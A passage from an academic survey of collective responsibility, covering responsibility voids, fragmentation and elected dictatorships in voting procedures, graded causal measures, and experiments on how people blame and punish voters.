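The gaps so far might only show that guaranteed prevention is too strict a test. A harder example is the *discursive dilemma*. In a version from *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021), a committee of three decides whether to invite a candidate to a job interview. The members vote on three separate questions rather than on the invitation itself, and the committee invites the candidate if a majority says yes to each.

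| Member | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Will do admin duties? | Member's own view: invite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | committee invites |

Suppose the invitation was a mistake. Philip Pettit thinks there may be no member to blame for a decision like this, since each answered the questions honestly and thought the candidate should be turned down. The committee has no such excuse, because it accepted all three premises and acted on them. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Pettit (2007) argues that organised groups such as businesses, universities and churches can be responsible because they face significant choices, can recognise the relative value of the options, and can choose accordingly. Since members may have excuses that the group lacks, Pettit and Christian List conclude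 that unless we hold the group itself responsible, there will be cases in which nobody answers for something that an agent clearly did.

Each question passed by 2 to 1, so every yes was pivotal. If member 1 had denied that the candidate could teach, the committee would not have sent the invitation. Each member is therefore responsible under the but-for test, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a degree of 1. There is a gap only if answering honestly excuses them.

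### Voids and fragmentation

In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees reject that excuse. They keep their three conditions for responsibility (agency, causal contribution and an opportunity to do otherwise) but make the third more precise. The *avoidance potential* of an option is the probability that someone who chooses it will not be a NESS cause of the outcome, given how likely they think the others' possible actions are. People are responsible for an outcome if they were a cause of it and another option had a higher avoidance potential than the one they chose.

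The surest way to avoid contributing to the invitation was to answer no to all three questions. Nobody did, so all three members are responsible. Braham and van Hees call Pettit's gap a *normative void*, because it exists only if there is a moral rule against voting strategically. There is some reason to accept that rule, though. The committee asks about teaching to find out whether the candidate can teach, and a member who calls a good teacher a bad one defeats that purpose.

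Duijf and Van De Putte show that some procedures leave a void even if members may answer untruthfully. Three experts assess a farm policy. The government adopts it if, according to the majority answers, it creates no significant inequality among farmers and produces a food surplus if and only if the country needs one. All three answer that the policy creates no significant inequality, that it produces a surplus, and that no surplus is needed. The government therefore rejects the policy, which proves to be a mistake.

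Duijf and Van De Putte hold someone responsible only if another ballot would have been at least as good at avoiding the result in every case and better in some. Here there was no such ballot. For example, an expert could have denied that there would be a surplus. But if the other two experts had disagreed with each other about that and both thought a surplus was needed, the denial would have blocked the policy, while the expert's actual answer would have let it through. This can't happen in the interview committee, where a yes never counts against the candidate. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids cannot arise when each answer always counts in the same direction, at least if no question requires unanimity.

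Braham and van Hees also describe *epistemic voids*, in which each person has a justified but false belief that rules out what actually happens. They think such voids are rare in committees. Elsewhere, voids can be ordinary. For example, if two friends go to different places and fail to meet, neither is responsible if neither place was the safer choice. The negligence measure also holds neither friend responsible. Failing to meet a friend is a small misfortune, but other coordination problems can be more serious. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who counts one in Indian share-cropping among the sources of poverty.

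A procedure can also *fragment* responsibility, so that different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. Suppose a hiring committee's votes are tied between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice and Ben are social choice theorists, and Charlie is an econometrician. Alice's supporter is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist, because a vote for Charlie would have made that less likely. But Alice was the only woman, so her supporter is not responsible for the appointment of a man. Charlie's supporter is responsible for the appointment of a man but not of a social choice theorist, and only the chair is responsible for both.

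Braham and van Hees prove that if a procedure has at least three possible outcomes and never produces a void or fragmentation, it has a *dictator*, someone who can bring about any outcome whatever the others do. They assume that the best way to promote an outcome is also the best way to avoid contributing to its defeat.

The proof starts from the fact that, without voids or fragmentation, anyone responsible for one feature of the outcome is responsible for all of them. If some people did their best for outcome *x* and it lost, they are not responsible for its defeat, and therefore not for any feature of the actual outcome. So when people pursue different outcomes, only those who pursued the winning one can be responsible. Braham and van Hees derive from this that if a group achieves *x* while everyone else pursues other outcomes, it can achieve *x* whatever the others do.

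Suppose the smallest group that can always achieve *x* has several members, and that one of them pursues *y*, the others pursue *x*, and everyone outside the group pursues *z*.

- If *z* wins, the outsiders can always achieve *z*, which is impossible because the group can always achieve *x*.
- If *x* wins, the group was not the smallest.
- So *y* must win, which means that this one member can always achieve *y*.

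Next, suppose this member pursues *x* and everyone else pursues *z*. The others cannot win, because they could then always achieve *z*, which is impossible when the member can always achieve *y*. So *x* wins, and the member can achieve *x* alone. This contradicts the assumption that the smallest group had several members. The same argument applies to every outcome, and the person must be the same each time, since two people cannot each guarantee a different outcome.

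Braham and van Hees point out two limits of the theorem. It treats every set of outcomes as a feature that somebody might be responsible for, even "the committee appointed someone bald". It also shows only that a void or fragmentation is possible, and either may require an unlikely combination of choices.

Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation over the other two evils. The 2000 American presidential election illustrates its drawbacks. George W. Bush won Florida and New Hampshire, although Al Gore and Ralph Nader together had more votes there. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, Nader's supporters in these states were responsible for Bush's victory and Gore's were not, because voting for Gore was a surer way to avoid contributing to it. Most of Nader's supporters were politically far from Bush, so they were responsible for a result that they had strong reasons to oppose. If they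 had voted for Gore, they would have been responsible for Nader's defeat.

### Voids among people who cooperate

Duijf (2018), in *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, argues that voids can occur only when people cooperate. People who cooperate ask "What should *we* do?" and then how to play their part, while people who compete ask "What should I do?" If the members of a committee each reasoned as individuals and were entitled to, the committee did not act as a group, so there is no group responsibility to pass on to its members. If they should have cooperated, those who didn't are to blame.

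Cooperation can leave a void when people disagree about the facts. Suppose two academics can grant tenure only if both vote for it. One rightly thinks the candidate is an excellent researcher, but the other doesn't, so the candidate doesn't get tenure. The academic who misjudged the research is to blame, unless they had good reasons for the misjudgement. Cooperation can also leave a void when people fail to coordinate. Suppose a footballer passes to the left while a team-mate runs to the right, and either side would have worked equally well. Neither player's expectation was less accurate than the other's, so neither is at fault unless an agreement or convention had made one side the obvious choice.

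In both cases, the void depends on somebody having a justified false belief. Duijf concludes that only such cases can justify holding a corporate body responsible in order to fill a void. Experts may therefore leave voids where laypeople would not, because experts' mistaken beliefs are more often justified.

The claim about competition follows partly from Duijf's definition of a void, which requires that the group is responsible and no member is. If people who are entitled to act for themselves cause a disaster together, there is no void in this sense, but the victims still have nobody to hold responsible.

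### Elected dictatorships

In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) ask which procedures can never leave a gap. They consider decisions between two outcomes, made in one or more steps, where everyone knows what happened in earlier steps. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for the outcome if, at some point on the way to it, they had a strategy that would have guaranteed the other outcome.

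Under this definition, the order of the votes can matter more than the result. Suppose the five committee members vote aloud in turn, and U wins by 3 to 2:

| Order of votes | Counterfactually responsible for U |
|---|---|
| A, A, U, U, U | all three supporters |
| U, U, A, A, U | the last voter |
| U, U, U, A, A | nobody |

A supporter of U could have guaranteed A only if two others had already voted for A. Nobody is responsible in a 4–1 vote, whatever the order of voting, or in any secret ballot.

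An agent who can guarantee either outcome at some point is a *dictator* at that point. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, illustrate this with American law-making, treating Congress as a single agent. Congress can reject a bill or send it to the President, who can sign or veto it. After a veto, Congress can override the President or let the bill die. Congress is a dictator from the start because it can reject any bill or pass it, overriding a veto if necessary. If the President vetoes a bill and Congress lets it die, both are responsible, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

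A procedure is an *elected dictatorship* if every possible course of events passes through a point where somebody is a dictator, not necessarily the same person each time. The American procedure is one, because Congress is a dictator at the start. Another is the procedure in which a committee always picks one member to choose between U and A. Naumov and Tao also give the example of a dean who can decide a question or hand it to a committee. The dean is a dictator at the start and so remains responsible for whatever the committee decides.

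They prove that a procedure never leaves a gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship. The "if" direction is easy because someone who could have guaranteed either outcome could have guaranteed the opposite of what happened, and is therefore responsible.

For the other direction, suppose that a procedure never leaves a gap, but some course of events never passes through a dictator. Someone must have been able to guarantee one of the outcomes at some point, or there would be a gap at the end. Suppose the first person able to do so could guarantee "no" but not "yes". From there, events can unfold so that this person keeps the power to guarantee "no", never gains the power to guarantee "yes", and the result is "no". Nobody else could have guaranteed "yes" from that point on, because this person could guarantee "no", and before that point nobody could guarantee anything. So nobody is responsible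 for the "no", which contradicts the assumption that the procedure never leaves a gap.

The rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles has such a gap. The President must authorise a launch, and two officers must then turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three are responsible, because each could have prevented it. If the President decides against a launch, nobody is responsible for that decision, because the President could not have guaranteed that the officers would turn their keys. This is strange, because the President made the choice alone. Naumov and Tao note that the President is responsible in another sense, for having seen to it that no launch took place.

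The theorem holds only when there are two outcomes. Suppose one person decides whether a second person will choose between "yes" and "maybe" or between "no" and "maybe". The second person can always avoid any particular result, so there is no gap, but neither person can bring about whichever of the three results they like.

### Avoiding diffusion

Naumov and Tao consider procedures in which people act one after another and know all the earlier moves. They prove that any such procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. Roughly, the last person with a real choice is responsible for the result they pick. If somebody earlier could have ruled that result out, they would be responsible too. So nobody earlier can have had the power to rule out any result, and the last person must still have every option.

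If only two people are involved, one of them must be a dictator from the start. One can treat the procedure as a game in which each person tries to be the first to reach a point where they are a dictator. One player always has a winning strategy in a two-player game of this kind, and that player can secure any result from the start.

The converse is false, since the American procedure is an elected dictatorship with diffusion. The theorem doesn't cover a majority vote by secret ballot, which has no dictator. Such a vote also has no diffusion, but only because no voter is ever counterfactually responsible for anything.

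### Hidden information and the difficulty of checking

In 2017, two candidates for a council seat in Northumberland, England, drew straws after a tied vote. Suppose Alice holds the straws and Bob draws. Bob can guarantee victory by drawing the winning straw, but he doesn't know which one it is, so it would be unfair to hold him responsible for losing. Naumov and Tao therefore require that a responsible agent *knew* how to bring about the other outcome.

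Gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships then no longer match exactly. A procedure has no gap if every course of events reaches a point where somebody knows how to bring about either outcome, but some gap-free procedures don't meet this condition. In every gap-free procedure, though, each course of events reaches a point where somebody knows how to bring about one outcome and has an action that would bring about the other, perhaps without knowing which action it is. Procedures with gaps can meet this weaker condition too. If Bob can also withdraw, he knows how to lose, and one of the straws would make him win, so the procedure meets the condition. Yet if he draws the wrong straw, nobody is responsible for his defeat.

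Checking a given procedure for gaps or diffusion can also be difficult. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* considers people who each act once, in a fixed order, where a logical formula defines which combinations of actions are harmful. There is no gap if *for every* harmful course of events *there is* a person with an action that avoids the harm *for every* later response. Problems with these three layers form a class called Π₃, and checking for gaps is as hard as any problem in the class. Checking for diffusion takes only two layers (Π₂), and so does checking that exactly one person is responsible for every harm, even though this includes checking for gaps. No efficient general method is known for any of these problems. One can check a fully written-out decision tree quickly, but the tree may grow exponentially with the number of people.

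### The price of always having someone responsible

A dictator would ensure that somebody is always responsible, but Braham and van Hees think the drawbacks are too great. A body with a single decision-maker loses the knowledge that several people bring to a decision and no longer represents them, and its other members have less opportunity to take responsibility. Electing the decision-maker preserves some participation but moves the responsibility gap to the election. If the committee elects a chair by secret ballot and the chair adopts U, the chair is responsible for U, but nobody is counterfactually responsible for electing that chair.

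Avoiding a gap does not require a dictator if only one of the two outcomes is harmful. Naumov and Tao's theorem requires a responsible person for every outcome, including the good ones, but their example of the dean and the committee would be much less interesting if only a "yes" could do damage. When two factories must both pollute to kill the fish, there is no gap for the death of the fish, yet neither factory is a dictator, because neither can kill the fish alone. Similarly, if U needed all five votes, every member would be responsible whenever the committee adopted it. This works as long as A is safe, but if rejecting U could also be a disaster, giving everyone a veto only moves the gap to the rejection of U.

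In many American states, a death-row prisoner escapes execution only if a clemency board and the governor both agree to clemency. If the board refuses clemency to an innocent prisoner, neither the board nor the governor is counterfactually responsible for the execution, since neither could have guaranteed clemency. This is true whichever of them decides first.

In other cases it does. Judges will disqualify a group of three dancers, a woman and two men, unless at least one man wears the same colour as the woman. If the dancers choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee success. If the woman chooses first, each man can match her, so both men are responsible for a disqualification. If she chooses last, she can match either man, so she alone is responsible. Having her choose last removes both the gap and the diffusion without making her a dictator, because she cannot guarantee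 a disqualification if the men have chosen different colours and she must pick one of the two. But if she can choose a third colour, she can guarantee either result, and the procedure is again an elected dictatorship.

A graded measure closes many gaps without any redesign. In the 4–1 vote, Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each supporter 1/2, and Baier and colleagues' strategic share gives each member 1/5. But a number above 0 does not always mean someone did wrong. The two footballers each have a causal share of 1/2 in the failed pass, since each could have matched the other, but neither chose worse than the other. In a large electorate, the shares also become so small that no one bears much responsibility.

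Holding the group responsible avoids that problem, because the group's responsibility does not shrink as it gains members. But a shortfall in the members' responsibility does not by itself prove that the group is responsible. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* objects that no fixed amount of responsibility has to be preserved. A group can give its members an excuse, for instance by creating an atmosphere of lawlessness, without becoming responsible itself. Pettit therefore needs his independent argument that organised groups can recognise reasons and act on them. That argument may apply to a hiring committee, but not to two competing factories or friends who go to different cafés.

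Even where the argument succeeds, the members have to do something about the group's failure. The interview committee could have voted directly on whether to invite the candidate, and would then have turned the candidate down unanimously. But for each requirement, a majority thought the candidate met it, so the committee would have had no consistent reasons to give for its decision. Someone has to choose between voting on each requirement and voting on the invitation before the next candidate applies. If the members can change the rules, they share a forward-looking responsibility for that choice.

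## How people assign responsibility to voters

Chockler and Halpern's formula rests on the intuition that voters in a large majority are less responsible than voters in a narrow one. Experiments can show whether other people agree. Psychologists have asked participants to rate how responsible the members of a group are for its result. Economists have held votes in which some participants could lose money, and let those participants punish the voters.

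### Team games

Many psychological experiments use team games instead of votes. In one game, a player must click a jumping dot a certain number of times before time runs out. The experimenters choose which combinations of individual successes make the team win, much as a voting rule determines which combinations of votes pass a proposal.

*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which a team of four wins only if C and D both succeed and at least one of A and B does too. Participants blamed A more for a defeat when only C succeeded than when only B did. Three players failed in both cases, so dividing the blame equally among them would give A a third each time. Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts the difference. When only C succeeded, one change would make A pivotal (D succeeding), so A's degree of responsibility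 is 1/2. When only B succeeded, it would take three changes (C and D succeeding and B failing), so A's degree is 1/4.

Lagnado and colleagues think people combine two considerations. *Pivotality*, which the formula measures once everyone has played, is how close a player came to deciding the result. *Criticality* is how much the team needed the player beforehand. They tested this with 40 people recruited online.

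The participants first rated how critical player A was in eight different teams. The average ratings correlated at only 0.62 with the probability that A would be pivotal if every player were equally likely to succeed or fail. (For votes, this probability is the Penrose–Banzhaf value.) The ratings correlated at 0.97 with a simpler rule, which gives 1 to a player whose success is necessary and divides 1 equally among players who can replace one another.

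The probability of being pivotal is a poor predictor of how critical people think a team member is. In a team of four where everyone must succeed, member A is pivotal only when the other three succeed, which has a probability of 1/8. If one success is enough, A is pivotal only when the other three fail, which also has a probability of 1/8. Yet the participants thought A was far more critical when all four had to succeed.

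They then saw the results of 36 games and rated A's responsibility for each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the prediction uses | Correlation with the ratings |
|---|---|
| Criticality (the simpler rule) | 0.67 |
| Whether A was pivotal, yes or no | 0.74 |
| The formula 1/(*k* + 1) | 0.77 |
| Criticality and whether A was pivotal | 0.89 |
| Criticality and the formula | 0.90 |

The formula hardly improves on a yes-or-no test here, mainly because the two make very similar predictions for these games. Individual comparisons favour the formula, however. In one set of games with equal criticality, A's average rating was 48 when A was two changes by other players away from being pivotal, 58 when A was one change away, and 82 when A was already pivotal. A but-for test would assign 0 in the first two cases. Criticality also mattered. In two games where A was one change away from being pivotal,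 A's rating was 66 if the team could not win without A and 25 if two other players could have replaced A.

Criticality sometimes led participants to reverse the formula's ranking. Suppose all four players fail. If one success would have been enough, each player was pivotal and has a degree of 1. If all four had to succeed, each has a degree of 1/4. Yet participants held A more responsible in the second case. Guaranteed prevention also fails to match their ranking, since a player could have prevented defeat alone only in the first case. The participants seem to have cared less about whether A could have saved the team than about whether the team could have won without A. If people judge lifeguards the same way, they will blame each of ten lifeguards who watch a swimmer drown less than they would blame a lone lifeguard, although each of the ten could have saved the swimmer.

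### Committee votes

In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum tested the formula on committees of three or five. They recruited 208 Americans online and showed each one 17 of 170 situations. The participant could see each member's party, which party supported the policy, how many votes it needed and how everyone had voted. The participant then rated one or two members who had voted for the winning option.

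Ratings rose with the formula's value whatever number of votes the policy needed. But the formula and criticality together explained only a third of the variation in the average ratings. Adding three other features raised this to 62%. In the full model, the features had these effects on a scale of 100 points:

| Feature | Change in the rating |
|---|---|
| The formula's value rises from 0 to 1 | +15 |
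| Criticality rises from 0 to 1 | +7 |
| The share of members who voted the same way rises from 0 to 1 | −27 |
| The member voted as their party would suggest | −4 |
| The policy passed | +9 |

People held members more responsible for surprising votes. They rated a lone supporter who got a policy through as more responsible than one of five supporters who were all needed, although the formula gives both a responsibility of 1.

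A voter's party affected how much responsibility people assigned only when the policy failed. People then held members of the party that supported the policy slightly more responsible for voting against it than members of the other party. Gerstenberg and colleagues' explanation is that these members were both more surprising and more critical, since people would have expected them to vote for the policy. When a policy passed, a supporter from the opposing party was more surprising but less critical, and the two effects may have cancelled out.

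For the committee that adopts U, the model predicts that, all else equal, a supporter's rating will be 13 points lower in a 4–1 vote than in a 3–2 vote, and 21 points lower in a 5–0 vote. This is a much smaller drop than the formula's, which goes from 1 to 1/3. Only about half of the 21 points comes from the distance to being pivotal, and the rest comes from having voted like everybody else.

Hoffmann-Kolss and Rolffs argue that members of large majorities seem less responsible because people excuse those who do what everybody else does. The ratings partly support this, since conformity lowered a member's rated responsibility. But being further from pivotal also lowered the ratings in a model that controlled for conformity, so excusing conformity does not fully explain the intuition.

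The experiment leaves some measures untested. Participants never rated members who had voted against the winning option, so we can't tell whether they would give the dissenter anything like the strategic share of 1/5. The policies were also identified only by number, so the ratings are for responsibility in a fairly neutral sense. People might judge differently if a policy caused harm, such as poisoning a river.

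### Punishing voters

*Blame and praise* (Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment at the University of Konstanz with students in groups of five voters and five recipients. The voters chose between a fair and an unfair way of dividing 50 points. They voted one after another, each seeing the earlier votes, and the option with at least three votes won. In one version, the fair split gave everyone 5 points, and the unfair split gave each voter 9 and each recipient 1.

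One recipient then received an extra point and could keep it or spend it on sanctioning the voters. Depending on the treatment, recipients could punish, reward or do both, and could assign up to seven points to a voter. Each treatment had 30 voters and 30 recipients. Before knowing which case would count, every recipient stated what they would do for all 32 possible vote sequences, in each of two versions of the choice.

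When recipients could only punish, they deducted an average of 4.04 points in total after an unfair result and 1.40 after a fair one. Much of this gap arises because unfair results involved more unfair votes, 3.4 on average compared with 1.6. If we ignore the few points deducted from fair voters, recipients deducted about 1.2 points per unfair vote when the unfair split won and 0.9 when it lost, so unfair voters who lost were not punished much less than those who won.

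The third vote for an unfair split was pivotal because it settled the result. On average, recipients deducted 1.18 points from the first person who voted for the unfair split, 0.99 from the second and 1.52 from the third. They punished a fourth or fifth unfair vote less, since the result was already certain. Rewards for fair votes followed the same pattern, averaging 0.94, 0.97 and 1.19 points for the first, second and third. But when recipients could both punish and reward, they did not treat the pivotal voter differently from the first two.

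Whether someone voted for the unfair split predicted sanctions best. The second-best predictor was whether they did so while both results were still possible. Both did better than two formulas from economics. The first divides responsibility in proportion to how much each vote raised the probability of the result. The second uses the probability that the opposite vote would have led to the opposite result. For example, if the votes are fair, unfair, fair, unfair, unfair, the first formula gives the three unfair voters 0.29, 0.34 and 0.37, and the second gives them 0.91, 1 and 1. None of the predictors explained more than about 18% of the variation in sanctions.

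One reason is that the recipients disagreed with each other. In the treatment with punishment only, Bhatia and colleagues found three patterns:

- About 30% of recipients punished little or not at all.
- Most punished people who had voted for the unfair split while it still mattered, and the pivotal voter most of all.
- The rest punished unfair votes whether or not they mattered.

The rewards-only treatment produced the same three patterns, but with just 30 people per treatment, the size of each group is uncertain. In an earlier version of *Blame and Praise*, Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022) sorted the same recipients by a different statistical method and put half of them in the group that punished little. They also found two recipients who mainly punished the first person to vote for the unfair split.

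### Is the pivotal voter really punished most?

The Konstanz design extends the experiment with three voters and three recipients in *Pivotality and Responsibility Attribution in Sequential Voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2014), which found that recipients punished pivotal voters significantly more than the others. The result with five voters agrees with this, at least when recipients can only punish.

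Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, ran the three-voter game with 270 participants but changed two things. One of the two splits was already selected as a default, and in half of the sessions the participants with better school grades became the voters. Recipients mainly punished the first person to choose the unequal split, and being pivotal was no longer the main reason for punishment. How participants got their roles made no significant difference.

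Kraus reasonably does not consider this a failed replication in the narrow sense, since every version of the new experiment had a default and none repeated the original conditions. A default may make the first unequal vote look more deliberate. Even so, if such a small change in procedure can shift the blame from the voter who settles the matter to the one who starts it, the original result is not a general rule. The reason for the punishment is also unsettled. Kraus's thesis, *An experimental study on responsibility attribution in sequential decision-making* (2023), seems to report the same experiment, but there Kraus attributes punishment to the unkindness of a choice.

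Other experiments also suggest that people blame whoever initiates a decision. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, voters had different numbers of votes, and recipients mainly punished the voter who had made the proposal and had the most votes. According to Kraus, neither a veto nor a voter's share of the votes reliably attracted punishment in that study. This counts against using power indices to predict blame, since those indices measure vetoes and voting weights. Kraus also cites a 2024 experiment by Caputo and Duch, who added a proposer to the three-voter game. Recipients punished proposers more for making an unfair proposal than for being pivotal.

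The Konstanz recipients showed slight signs of the same interest. When Anselm and colleagues tracked their eye movements, the recipients looked more at the first person to vote for the winning split than at the pivotal voter, even though they punished the pivotal voter more.

### How people act when they may not be pivotal

Voters seem to expect these reactions. Bartling and colleagues found that some avoided being pivotal by voting so that the decision passed to somebody else. In the Konstanz experiment, 63 of the 90 voters chose the unfair split in both versions when they decided alone. When these 63 voted third in a group, they chose it in 60% of cases if the first two votes had differed, but in only 51% if both had been unfair and a third would settle the result. Voters of all kinds also took about 0.6 seconds longer to decide when their vote could settle the result.

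The same 63 people often voted fairly when their vote could no longer change the result. The fourth voter chose the fair split in 68% of cases after three unfair votes and in 93% after three fair votes. By voting fairly, they could avoid punishment or collect a reward without giving up any of the money from the split.

Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) found in *Receiving credit* that people earned higher rewards when they made a fair decision themselves than when a delegate made it for them.

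In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered people money for agreeing to the killing of a mouse. Some participants decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if at least one member agreed. A significantly higher proportion of people agreed in groups than alone. In an earlier version of the study, *Organizations, Diffused Pivotality and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk and Szech report that people were more likely to agree the less pivotal they thought they were.

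Under this rule, the mice will probably die even if each person is fairly unlikely to agree to the killing. If each of the eight agrees with probability 0.3, at least one will agree in 94% of groups. Someone who agrees makes a difference only if the other seven all refuse, and the probability of that is about 8%. Agreeing therefore kills an expected 0.66 mice, fewer than the one mouse that a person deciding alone would kill. By Kagan's standard of expected difference, agreeing in the group is the smaller wrong, even though the group will almost certainly kill all eight mice.

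Heitzig and Hiller call this excuse dodging, and the experiment suggests that they are right to worry about it, because people are more willing to do harm when they can tell themselves that someone else will probably agree. But the finding does not show that the excuse is a bad one. A defender of Kagan's view could accept all the results and conclude that one should never let eight people decide by this rule.

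### Which measures come closest

No measure agrees with all of the main findings.

| Finding | Measures that agree | Measures that disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters are less responsible when the majority is larger | 1/(*k* + 1), share *β*, Recursive Measure | risk, negligence |
| People who were not pivotal still bear some responsibility | NESS test, 1/(*k* + 1), share *β* | but-for test |
| People punish a vote for the harmful option even if it loses | risk, negligence | all measures of causal contribution |
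| People punish a vote less if the result is already certain | risk, negligence | 1/(*k* + 1) and share *β*, if the model contains only the votes |
| Players are more responsible if the team could not win without them | none of the backward measures | 1/(*k* + 1) |

Chockler and Halpern's formula predicts people's judgments best when they rate responsibility for a result. It gets the direction of the ratings right, but the ratings differ less between large and small majorities than it predicts. People also consider how much the group needed a person and how unusual that person's vote was, which the formula omits.

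Heitzig and Hiller's risk measure predicts punishment surprisingly well. When members vote openly in turn, it assigns 1 to everyone who votes for the harmful option while both results are still possible, and 0 to anyone who votes for it later. The second-best predictor of punishment in the Konstanz experiment assigns the same values under another name. The measure doesn't predict the extra punishment for pivotal voters, or the punishment some recipients gave for votes that could no longer change the result.

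The two results are compatible because the participants were answering different questions. The outcome of the vote affects how much a member had to do with a policy's adoption, but it matters much less to whether a voter deserves to lose money for trying to take someone else's.

### What these judgments can prove

Neither method directly measures what people believe about moral responsibility. A question such as "How responsible is player A?" doesn't specify the kind of responsibility, and failing to click on a dot isn't morally wrong. Punishment is closer to blame, but it cost the recipient a point, so a recipient who blamed the voters may still have preferred to keep the money.

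Averages can also hide differences between recipients. If some recipients punish every unfair voter equally and others mainly punish the pivotal one, the average shows moderate punishment for all unfair voters and a little more for the pivotal one. A formula could match this average perfectly without describing what any recipient thinks is right.

Even a judgment that nearly everyone shares may be mistaken. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013), in *Attributing Responsibility*, describe a study in which Jones and Cooper each toss a coin and win $1,000 apiece if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails, and they win nothing. When asked who would blame the other more, 92% of participants said Jones. But neither player controlled how their coin landed, and a different result on either coin would have won them the money. It would be absurd to revise a theory of responsibility so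 that it assigns Cooper more blame. People might make the same mistake about the last voter in a sequence, whose vote also seems to settle the outcome.

Experiments can test the factual claims in philosophical arguments. An author who supports a formula by saying that "we" judge a case in a certain way is making a claim about people that may be false. Experiments can also show what a judgment depends on. Suppose people excuse voters in a large majority partly because their votes were unsurprising. If we think that how surprising a vote is shouldn't matter in a secret ballot, we have a reason to trust the judgment less. But we need a moral argument, not an experiment, to establish that it shouldn't matter.

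Experiments bear more directly on the question for those who think blame is meant to prevent harm. Lagnado and colleagues suggest that ordinary judgments may serve this purpose. If blame is meant to prevent harm, we should ask how voters would respond to a rule for assigning it. If people blamed only the pivotal voter, the first two votes for U would carry no blame. If they blamed every vote for U equally, members could avoid blame by voting against U once it had already won, as many of the Konstanz voters did. Blaming every vote for U cast while A could still win, and ignoring later votes, avoids both problems. Those who think people should get the blame they deserve, whatever its effects, have no reason to accept this argument.
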